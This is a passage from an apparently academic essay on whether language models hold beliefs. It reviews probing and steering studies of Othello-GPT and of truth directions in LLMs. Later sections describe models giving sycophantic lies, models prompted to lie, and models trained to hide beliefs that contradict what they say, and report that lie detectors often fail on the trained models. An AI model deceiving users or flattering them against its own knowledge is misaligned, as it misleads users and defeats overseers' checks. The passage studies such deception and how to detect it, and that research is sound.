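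If the edited board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted as mistakes both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The edited network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, against 2.68 for the unedited network. Each wrong move on the list displaces a right one and so counts twice, so the edited network listed about six wrong moves per hundred positions and the unedited one 134. On a second set of positions, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is more impressive because the network can't have found the answer by recalling a similar game.

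### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this result came from labelling the discs as black or white. When they instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6 percent accuracy. Linear probes using the black and white labels had never passed 75 percent.

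The reason is a small piece of algebra. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = s · t

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of s and t gives their product. A disc with s = +1 is black half the time and white the other half, so even a direction that carries s perfectly doesn't help a linear probe predict colour. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer can compute the product, which is why Li and colleagues' second kind of probe succeeded.

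Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the legality rule distinguishes discs only as one's own or the opponent's, so a network that codes the board this way can use the same computation for both players. They found that the probe works even on a network with a single layer. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves.

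With the new labels, an edit needs just one vector addition per layer. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the residual stream. The predicted moves then contained 0.10 mistakes on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. To remove a disc, they added the direction for "empty", and the average was 0.02 mistakes, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

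Researchers thus propose what a state represents, and a bad proposal can lead them to miss a state that exists. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They illustrate it with a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could describe this neuron as a non-linear code for distance or as a linear code for squared distance.

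On Lewis's account, the causes and effects of a state settle what it is about, so a researcher can't assign it any content they like. The state for the square C4 is typically caused by moves that leave C4 in the hands of the player about to move, and it typically makes certain moves available to that player. Its content is therefore closer to "C4 is mine" than to "C4 is black". Unlike a spectator's description of the board, the code for nearly every disc reverses after every turn, although most of the discs have not changed.

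An edit at a single position can't show whether the model represents a square as "mine" or as black, because when black is about to move, making C4 "mine" also makes it black. The two descriptions can be distinguished only by comparing many positions. Under the "mine" description, one direction works on both players' turns, while under the black description its sign would have to switch between turns. The case for "mine" therefore rests on preferring the simpler mapping, the same kind of restriction that Sutter and colleagues' theorem made necessary.

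### One board or many local rules

A person keeps track of an Othello game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer can't do this because it would need a layer for each move. A game can have up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. At each position, the network has to work out the current board from the list of moves within those eight layers.

The model seems to track the board with a large collection of local rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises work from 2024 that traced one such rule to a neuron in an early layer, which fires after a trapping move and updates the model's representation of the trapped discs. Roughly, if a disc has just been placed on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 shift toward "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also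 sometimes wrong, since B4 may already be "mine", and later layers then correct the result. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues (2025) described neurons by fitting a decision tree to each one, and found many in the later layers that detect particular patterns of trapped discs.

These findings are evidence against an elegant algorithm, but the model could still have a single state for each square. People come to believe that it is raining by looking out of the window, hearing the roof or seeing a wet umbrella, and it is the same belief each time. Similarly, if hundreds of neurons write to the same direction for C4 and hundreds of others read from it, that direction can still play the role of a belief about C4. A route from the moves to the prediction that bypassed the model's representation of the board would be a more serious problem for this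 view.

Nanda and colleagues found signs that, late in a game, the model can predict legal moves without first computing the full board. For each position they recorded the first layer at which the whole board could be decoded correctly and the first at which the model predicted the legal moves correctly. From about move 30, the model often predicted the moves at an earlier layer. This remained true when they required only 90 percent of the board, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a cruder method may be good enough. Yet edits to the board state still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors against a baseline of 1.99. The researchers suggest that early layers may make a rough guess, which later layers refine using the board. If so, the board state still shapes the final prediction in the end game, but other computations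 also contribute to it.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, offer evidence that the representation of the board is more unified. A linear probe treats the board as 192 separate directions, three for each of 64 squares. They trained a different probe, made up of a vector for each square, a vector for each of the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", and a matrix that combines the two. The separate directions can be recovered from these parts, whose geometry matches the layout of the board. This shared structure is close to Lewis's idea of a single state of belief that covers many propositions. But the network may not use this compact description of the directions. A researcher could test whether it does by altering the shared vector for "mine" and checking whether the network's treatment of every square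 changes.

### Two histories, one board

If the network tracks the board, it should treat two games the same way once they reach the same board, regardless of the moves that led there. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a compression score, which measures how often the network allows the same continuations after two move sequences that end in the same state. Its distinction scores measure whether the network correctly captures how the allowed continuations differ after sequences that end in different states.

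"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that counting legal predictions is too lenient a test of whether a model tracks the board. In a game where two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until it is full, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the grid makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues' two networks did very differently on the test:

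| | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid games when 10% of moves are replaced by random legal ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-move network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Tournament network | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The tournament network may have scored zero partly because it used information beyond the board state. The test counts a move as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1 percent, and a single disagreement fails a pair of games that reach the same board. Tournament players choose their moves, so two openings that reach the same board still carry different information about who is playing and what they are likely to do next. A network that used this information would fail the test even if it tracked the board perfectly. But that doesn't explain why the network began making illegal moves after a few unexpected legal ones, which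 a network with a sound board state should handle. The probe had decoded this network's board with about 90 percent accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues found the same gap in networks trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. A linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time, yet even the best network failed the compression test on half the states. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes may wrongly indicate a sound world model.

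Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, later tested how a network uses the board when it learns a new task. They gave every Othello board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a network briefly on a few labelled games, and looked at its answers on others, repeating this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games with the same board, and often different answers for two games with different boards. They compared networks already trained on Othello with networks that started from random weights.

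For the transformer, Othello training barely changed the first measure (0.703 against 0.708) but lowered the second from 0.843 to 0.624, so the trained network was more likely to lump different boards together. It tended to group boards that allow the same legal moves. The researchers also trained Mamba networks, which are another type, to write out the whole board. The boards they wrote were often wrong in places but still gave the right set of legal moves, so the researchers concluded that the network had recovered "enough of" the board.

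These results are hard to reconcile with a linear probe that reads nearly every square correctly, but the two methods measure different things. The probe shows what information the activations contain, while the fine-tuning test shows what information the network can most easily be trained to use in a short round of extra training. Because that training changes the weights, a failure doesn't show that the original network ignored the board. It still bears on whether the state is a belief about the board, since someone who knows where all the discs are can say who has more of them without being trained to answer that question. Vafa and colleagues ran almost this test by training networks to say which colour had more discs, and the networks that had relied more on the board in the first test also did better on this one.

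### Chess and larger language models

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports similar results for a language model trained on records of chess games. Linear probes recovered the board from the model's activations, and editing the model's representation of the board changed its moves as expected. The activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill, and editing that estimate made the model play better or worse.

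Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report decoding the board with up to 99 percent accuracy and finding strong similarities between the models' board features. This makes it less likely that the board representation is an accident of one small network. However, these models also had to learn from Othello games, so the results provide little evidence about the states they form when they read ordinary text.

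Evidence from ordinary language is more limited. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the activations of two language models, fine-tuned on simple synthetic stories, weakly encoded the situation in the story. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was 0.21, meaning that it often accepted a statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. The best model scored 0.53. All eight models are now several generations old, and the researchers tested only their answers, not their internal states.

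### How much of the belief role the board state plays

In the random-move network, the board state plays the evidential role of belief very well. The moves determine the state, which is nearly always right, and when a researcher alters it in one layer, the next layer may restore it to fit the moves. Forming the state takes some inference, since the input doesn't include which discs a move flips.

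The board state fits the inferential role of belief less well. If predicting E3 as a possible move counts as concluding that E3 is legal, the edits show that conclusions follow from the state. But Li and colleagues edited only the activations at the latest move. Someone who came to think that C4 was white would still think so on later moves, and would expect C4 to turn black if black trapped it five moves later. Othello-GPT works out each board from the list of moves, which the edit doesn't change, so the edit's effect may well be gone at the next position.

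It is harder to say whether the board state guides action, because predicting a legal move may not be an action. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT, together with a fixed procedure for predicting moves, as an "agent system", and a program that plays the top prediction does make moves in a game. But the random-move network learned from games in which nobody was trying to win. Its best strategy was to give every legal move the same probability. Training therefore did not reward it for preferring one legal move to another, and its output is better described as a list of the legal moves than as a choice among them.

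A defender could reply that the network has a desire to make legal moves, stored permanently in its weights. But no input would produce or change this desire, and no experiment could swap it for another while holding the board fixed. In the causal model of the belief role, D would be a constant, and the inference I and the action A would be the same output, so editing the board can't show that one state serves two purposes. And since Lewis defines belief and desire together, a network with a good candidate for belief and none for desire is at best a near-realization. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a similar verdict about language models in general. They use Othello-GPT as a main example of internal states that carry information and cause behaviour, but think it is still open whether language models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and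 desire also require.

The tournament network looks more like an agent, because it learned from people who were playing to win. When Li and colleagues mapped which squares influenced each of its predictions, they found many that had nothing to do with legality. But it also failed Vafa and colleagues' 2024 test, so its board state is the weaker candidate for belief. Karvonen's chess model comes closer to having both belief and desire, since its representation of the board and its estimate of player skill together affect its move, though an estimate of skill is not a desire to win. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess engine Leela represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice depends on them. However, Leela receives the board directly, so it doesn't have to infer it from evidence.

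Finding a second use for the board state would strengthen the case that it plays the role of belief, even if nothing in the model plays the role of desire. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a family of Othello-like games, each with its own starting board, rule for which moves are legal and rule for how a move changes the board. A researcher could train one network on two games that differ only in which moves are legal. If the network used a single board state for both, editing one square would change its predictions differently in each game, as that game's rule requires.

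## Directions that separate true from false statements

A program can compute every fact that an Othello network ought to represent, but this isn't possible for a model trained on ordinary text, which can be about anything. Researchers have therefore looked for a direction along which a model's activations separate true statements from false ones on any subject. Such a direction might be what marks a proposition as held true. It would also resemble Lewis's single state of belief, because it would be the same for statements about cities, numbers and chemical elements.

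### Early probes and the word "not"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for this direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They turned each question into a pair of texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and trained a probe to give the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The training minimised

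(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalises giving both texts 0.5: it is 0.25 in that case, but only 0.0025 when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The method also removes the obvious difference in wording between the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. It then relies on truth being the most prominent remaining difference, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that some other property may be more prominent.

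In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave a model single statements on several topics and recorded its activations in one layer. They then used labeled examples to train a small neural network to classify the statements as true or false from those activations. The network was highly accurate on their data, and they described the project as extracting the model's internal belief.

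The probes' training data contained claims like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that this reduced accuracy on a set of common facts from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would give. Some extra training on other negated statements did not help. The unsupervised method was also unreliable when negation changed the wording. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere, so nobody had yet shown that they were detecting beliefs.

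### Changing the verdict

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with cleaner data and interventions. They used short, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, including negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or". They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

They suggested that negation had caused so much trouble because a model may represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing is with China. Close association goes with truth in plain statements about cities but with falsehood in negated ones, since "Beijing is not in China" contains the same association. A probe trained only on plain statements can't distinguish truth from close association, whereas one also trained on negations has to rely on something else. Training on both kinds of statement improved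 the probes' accuracy on other subjects.

To find where the model stores its assessment, Marks and Tegmark used two prompts, one ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and the other with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt, one position and layer at a time. Some of the copies that made the model more likely to call the false claim true were at the statement's last word and full stop, where the model has read the whole claim.

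They then steered at these positions. Their direction was simply the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, scaled so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The model had to continue "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE. If PD is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect of the push on false statements is

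(PD after the push − PD for false statements) ÷ (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added to false statements about Spanish words and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. A direction fitted to the same data by logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52. It classified the Spanish statements about as accurately, so directions with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their effect on the model.

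These experiments explained the earlier failure and supplied the evidence of use that Levinstein and Herrmann had demanded. Williams and colleagues cite the exchange as an example of philosophical criticism improving an experiment. But Marks and Tegmark measured only how changing a statement's activations affected the model's TRUE or FALSE verdict on that same statement.

### Two directions instead of one

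Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a more exact account of the trouble with negation. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximated the activation for a statement on a given topic as

μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. As with the black and white discs in Othello, a sign that depends on context makes a property look inconsistent until a researcher takes the context into account.

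A probe trained only on affirmative statements sees p = 1 every time, so it learns roughly t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the difference between true and false runs along t_G − t_P. How well the probe copes with them depends on

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally strong, this is zero and the probe performs at chance, much as Levinstein and Herrmann observed. If t_P is stronger, the probe gets negated statements backwards. The formula also fits Marks and Tegmark's results across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. The directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles later and finally aligned, as they would be if t_P dominated at first and t_G at the end.

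In LLaMA3-8B, t_G alone separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction t_G also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. Similar pairs of directions appeared in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models. The failure on negation therefore does not rule out a general truth direction. Bürger and colleagues left the effects of intervening on these directions to later work.

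### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should satisfy to count as a belief. All four come in degrees, much like Lewis's nearness of realization. Three correspond roughly to parts of the belief role, and the fourth, uniformity, concerns whether a single state fills that role.

| Condition | What it requires | Closest match |
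|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right about things the model should know | Evidential role |
| Coherence | Readings of negated, reworded and combined sentences fit together | Inferential role |
| Use | The model draws on the state, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | Action-guiding role |
| Uniformity | The same state, read in the same way, serves for every subject | Common occupant |

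Accuracy and coherence only loosely match the evidential and inferential roles of belief. The evidential role concerns how a creature responds to its evidence, so someone raised on bad textbooks should have false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that Lewis's principle is closer to reasonableness, since he would attribute to people the errors we would make with their evidence and training, but they prefer accuracy because it is easier to test. Coherent probe readings do not show that one state produced another, as inference requires. A probe might give consistent scores to "the bridge is closed" and "the bus will not run" only because the text determines each score separately.

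The condition of use can require more than a change in the model's true-or-false judgments. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a prompt about someone who is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If shifting an internal state toward "false" for the claim that umbrellas keep people dry made the model recommend the newspaper, the state would be functioning as a belief. They don't require the model to have desires, though, so a state could meet their condition without playing the full role of a belief in guiding action.

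They justify uniformity as a convenience for researchers, who otherwise could not tell where to look for each new belief. On their view, a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief. The uniformity condition is close to the question of a common occupant, and they found the weakest evidence for it.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

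Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, put uniformity to a much harder test. They collected five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, which asks whether an action is wrong

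Most sets had about 1,200 statements, half of them false. The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with logistic regression probes fitted to its activations at layer 33. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of statement it was trained on, and also worked well on the other four types.

Ying and colleagues then tried two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again after adding the biography of an invented expert who favoured a particular answer. In 8.5 percent of cases the model switched to the expert's answer. They compared these cases with others in which the expert favoured the model's original answer, so that the model agreed with the expert in both but contradicted its original answer only in the sycophantic cases. For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person,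 so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

On both sets, the probes for the five types of truth scored around 0.55, close to guessing. But one probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. Two sets may therefore share a direction even when probes transfer poorly between them, because a probe trained on only one set may fail to find it.

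The geometry of the probes makes the same point. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes from different tasks were nearly at right angles, and had concluded that models have several distinct notions of truth. Ying and colleagues measured the similarity of two probe directions a and b as

aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

in which Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure ignores dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. It explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), against 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and probes with matching scores should do equally well. But it does show that a right angle in a space of 8,192 dimensions is poor evidence of separate representations.

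However, the directions for different types of truth are partly separate. Ying and colleagues removed from the activations everything that linearly predicts one type of truth. New probes for the other types stayed nearly perfect on their own data but no longer transferred to some of the others, and the pattern of lost transfer depended on which type was removed. The researchers infer that directions of every degree of generality coexist, and they estimate that those shared by three to six domains carry the most weight. Training a model to be a helpful assistant also moves sycophantic lies away from the other types. Probes trained on four of the types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

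### Why the broadest direction did not steer

The steering experiment used a smaller model, Llama-8B, which had shown a similar pattern of transfer. Ying and colleagues extracted one general direction from several domains combined and, after removing what the domains shared, a set of directions specific to each domain. They added each direction at layer 15 while the model processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the log-probability difference between the right answer and a wrong one of the same kind. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7 percent, because it raised the probability of the wrong answer more than that of the right one.

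Reading and steering require different things of a direction. To be readable across domains, a direction only has to produce scores that differ between true and false statements in each one. A probe can find such a direction by adding up separate signals. If one direction separates true facts from false ones and another separates honest agreement from flattery, a mixture of the two may separate both, even if nothing later in the network uses the mixture. Ying and colleagues suggest this explanation for their result.

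A simple calculation shows how such a mixture could even do harm. Suppose that a push along the factual direction raises the preference for right answers by 0.05, and an equally long push along the sycophancy direction lowers it by 0.15. The second number is invented, though the researchers did find that the sycophancy direction hurt more than the general one. If small effects add up, an equal mixture of the same length changes the preference by

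(0.05 − 0.15) ÷ √2 ≈ −0.07

However, the mixture would have to consist of underlying directions, not the specific ones that Ying and colleagues extracted. Their procedure removes the general directions first, so the specific directions it then extracts cannot add up to the general ones.

The result counts against the simplest version of a common occupant, in which one direction both records truth on every subject and determines the model's answers. It does not directly support the scattered-roles hypothesis, because that hypothesis assigns the roles of belief to different mechanisms, while the differences found here are between subjects. A model might have one state for factual belief and another for ethical belief, each playing the whole role of belief in its own area. Lewis's system of belief could perhaps be divided this way, as long as its parts interact, for example when a factual belief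 changes an ethical one.

The evidence for either conclusion is weak. The effects are small, and are mostly changes in the model's confidence where it already favoured the right answer. The test also used only factual questions, which suit directions learned from facts. A fairer comparison would steer the model along the general direction and also measure the effect on logical, fictional and ethical answers, and on whether the model gives in to the expert. Ying and colleagues fitted their probes with logistic regression, which is another reason for caution because Marks and Tegmark found that the fitting method matters.

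### What else the direction might record

The most obvious alternative explanation is that truth probes might be detecting how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on passages that were not factual claims and that ended in either a probable or an improbable word. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge. For example, true negated statements about cities tend to be less probable than false ones (r = −0.63), because "France" is the most natural continuation of "Paris is not in". The truth probes therefore cannot be detecting probability alone.

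The interventions rule out this explanation less clearly. A direction learned from the probable and improbable passages scored 0.70 in turning false verdicts to true in the 13-billion-parameter model, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. They tested every intervention on statements about Spanish words, for which truth and probability are strongly correlated (r = 0.95). Running the same test on negated statements would separate truth from probability.

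They also accept that their simple statements cannot separate truth from what is commonly believed. This limitation matters less for a question about belief, because a language model's evidence consists mostly of what people have written, so a state that follows common opinion could be playing the evidential role properly. The two can be distinguished when the training text also includes corrections of common opinion, such as encyclopedia entries that debunk a popular myth. If the direction still classifies the myth as true, it tracks what people commonly say rather than what the evidence as a whole supports.

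The fictional statements in Ying and colleagues' data raise a similar problem. Probes trained on empirical truths also give high scores to "Peter Pan can fly", though it is not literally true. Perhaps the model treats such sentences as short for "in the story, Peter Pan can fly", which is true. Or the direction may track only whether a sentence agrees with texts on its subject.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way a direction separating true from false statements could arise. True statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false alongside false, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will predict the next words better. Their one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones linearly. They found a corresponding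 pattern in larger pretrained models. On this account the network does use the direction, but may use it more to estimate how reliable a document is than to record what is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) defends another alternative, that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge and not whether its output is true.

The direction might instead track what the user expects, which the dishonest-person prompt tests. The labels in that set count true statements as lies, so a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations should score near 1. The actual scores of around 0.55 fit neither possibility and are more consistent with a probe that picks up a mixture of properties, which coincide in ordinary statements but differ under an unusual prompt.

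### Whose truth

A model can also write as a character whose opinions it has no reason to share. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas with false convictions, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. They applied eight probes from earlier work, and many failed. The failures were worst when correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt, so a probe could not separate them by recognising the prompt. They call for training data in which truth is not correlated with such confounding properties.

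Models represent more than one point of view. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories, including one in which a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her noticing. Linear probes on many attention heads could identify what was really in the pitcher. Probes on a smaller group of heads in the middle layers could also identify what Noor believed, with an accuracy above 80 percent. Pushing the model's activations along the direction for "true according to Noor, but actually false" raised its score on questions about mistaken beliefs from 33 to 66 percent, but lowered its score on questions about correct beliefs from 95 to 85 percent. A similar push raised its score on predicting what a mistaken character would do from 30 to 41 percent.

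Zhu and colleagues treat the model's record of what is really in the pitcher as the model's own belief. That record could equally be of what the narrator asserts, since the model has no grounds for thinking that Noor exists. To find a model's own beliefs, a researcher has to separate what the model accepts as true from what is true according to its input text.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models whose beliefs were known in advance, because they had been trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney verified these beliefs in the reasoning that the models write before answering, and checked that they carried over to new tasks. When models were simply prompted to lie, four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models. On the 13 trained models, activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse.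 Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that show up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### From the verdict to what follows from it

Most of these experiments test whether a state responds to truth or changes the model's verdict on one statement. To play the inferential role of belief, the state must also affect the conclusions the model draws from that statement. For example, if a researcher pushes "the bridge is closed" toward false, the model should also become more confident that the bus will run.

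*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied three probing methods to four models and tested how a hypothesis's position along the probe's direction changed when it followed different premises. Supporting and contradicting premises did affect its position. So did contexts that should have made no difference, and the size of that effect suggests that the direction also carries information about the surrounding text. Moving the premises along the direction partly determined where the related hypotheses fell on it.

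This is the best evidence that a truth direction has an inferential role, because the same direction marks the premise and helps determine how the conclusion is marked. The effect is only partial, so other information about the premise also contributes. If attention heads simply copied the premise's mark to later sentences, pushing the premise toward true would push every hypothesis toward true alike, whereas inference would push toward false any hypothesis that the premise contradicts.

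The experiment's outcome was also a reading of the direction, not text that the model wrote. Ying and colleagues later measured how steering changed the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, but they did not test the conclusions that the model drew from an altered statement. To connect the two, a researcher could shift the representation of "the bridge is closed" along the direction without mentioning truth or falsehood in the prompt, then ask about the bus and record both the conclusion's position along the direction and the model's answer.

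## From decoded belief to chosen action

To test whether a decoded state guides action, researchers have to connect it to a choice. Two studies do this and seem to disagree. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the decoded beliefs drive the model's answers. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model can hold the relevant information and still choose badly, and that editing its activations rarely changes the choice.

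### Belief dominance

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions that the models already answered correctly, but added a false claim, for example that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a final answer. In this example, the researchers treated the representations of "Paris" and "New York" that formed during the reasoning as competing beliefs, and the final answer as the action.

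They used the model itself to decode these representations, with a method called Patchscopes. They copied the activations from one layer at one step of the reasoning, started a second run of the same model on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and overwrote the activations at "x" with the copy. If the second run produced text that mentioned Paris, the copied state counted as containing Paris. They tried this at several layers of the second run, and one success was enough. The belief dominance of an answer b is then

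BD(b) = (layer-and-step pairs from which b can be decoded) ÷ (all layer-and-step pairs examined)

The key score is the dominance of the stored answer minus the dominance of the suggested one. If "Paris" can be decoded from 60 of 100 pairs and "New York" from 25, the score is 0.35. The researchers examined a band of middle and upper layers, and only steps where they could decode at least one of the two answers.

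The median differences in the factual task were:

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The suggested answer, in an unrelated sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
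| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A claim from Britannica moved the balance further toward the false answer than the same claim from Reddit, by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. People also give more weight to better sources, so this matches a small part of the evidential role of belief. Mentioning the false answer in an unrelated sentence had much less effect than asserting it, so the score measures more than whether a word appears in the prompt.

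The last two rows are harder to interpret as belief. An instruction to defer to the user is not evidence about France, and a person who received it might say "New York" but still believe that the capital is Paris. Yet the instruction shifted Gemma's score more than the choice of source did. Belief dominance may therefore partly measure which answer the model is preparing to give.

To test for causation, the researchers took a state that contained the answer the model had not chosen. They added it to the activations at every tenth step of the reasoning, starting in the first half, and rescaled the result to the activations' original length. They then measured the gap between the two answers' logits, which are the scores the network gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The gap moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, the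 task and the answer they were promoting. Chance would give 50 percent. A small move that left the final answer unchanged also counted as a success, so these figures do not show how often the model changed its answer.

### Whether "Paris" is a belief about France

The content of a belief is a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues decoded only a name. The model could form the same representation of Paris when it considers where the Louvre is or which city it has just ruled out. The researchers average over the whole reasoning so that a brief mention of a rejected answer has little effect, but the average still does not show what the model takes to be true of Paris.

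Their second task shows the problem more clearly. The model has to identify what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", where the candidate beliefs are "flower" and "bee". A model could represent the flower strongly because the sentence is about flowers, without having worked out what "it" refers to.

The decoding step may also add information. Suppose a copied state represents only "the capital of France", before the network has retrieved the name. The second run can use the model's stored information about France and might well write "Paris" on its own. Like the flexible mappings in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the decoder could then supply some of what the researchers attribute to the original state.

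The injected state could have raised the logit of "New York" just by making the name more available. Repeating the injection with a different question, such as which of the two cities is not the capital of France, could test this. A model that believed the false claim should then favour Paris, while a model for which the name was only more available would still favour New York.

### The belief-action gap

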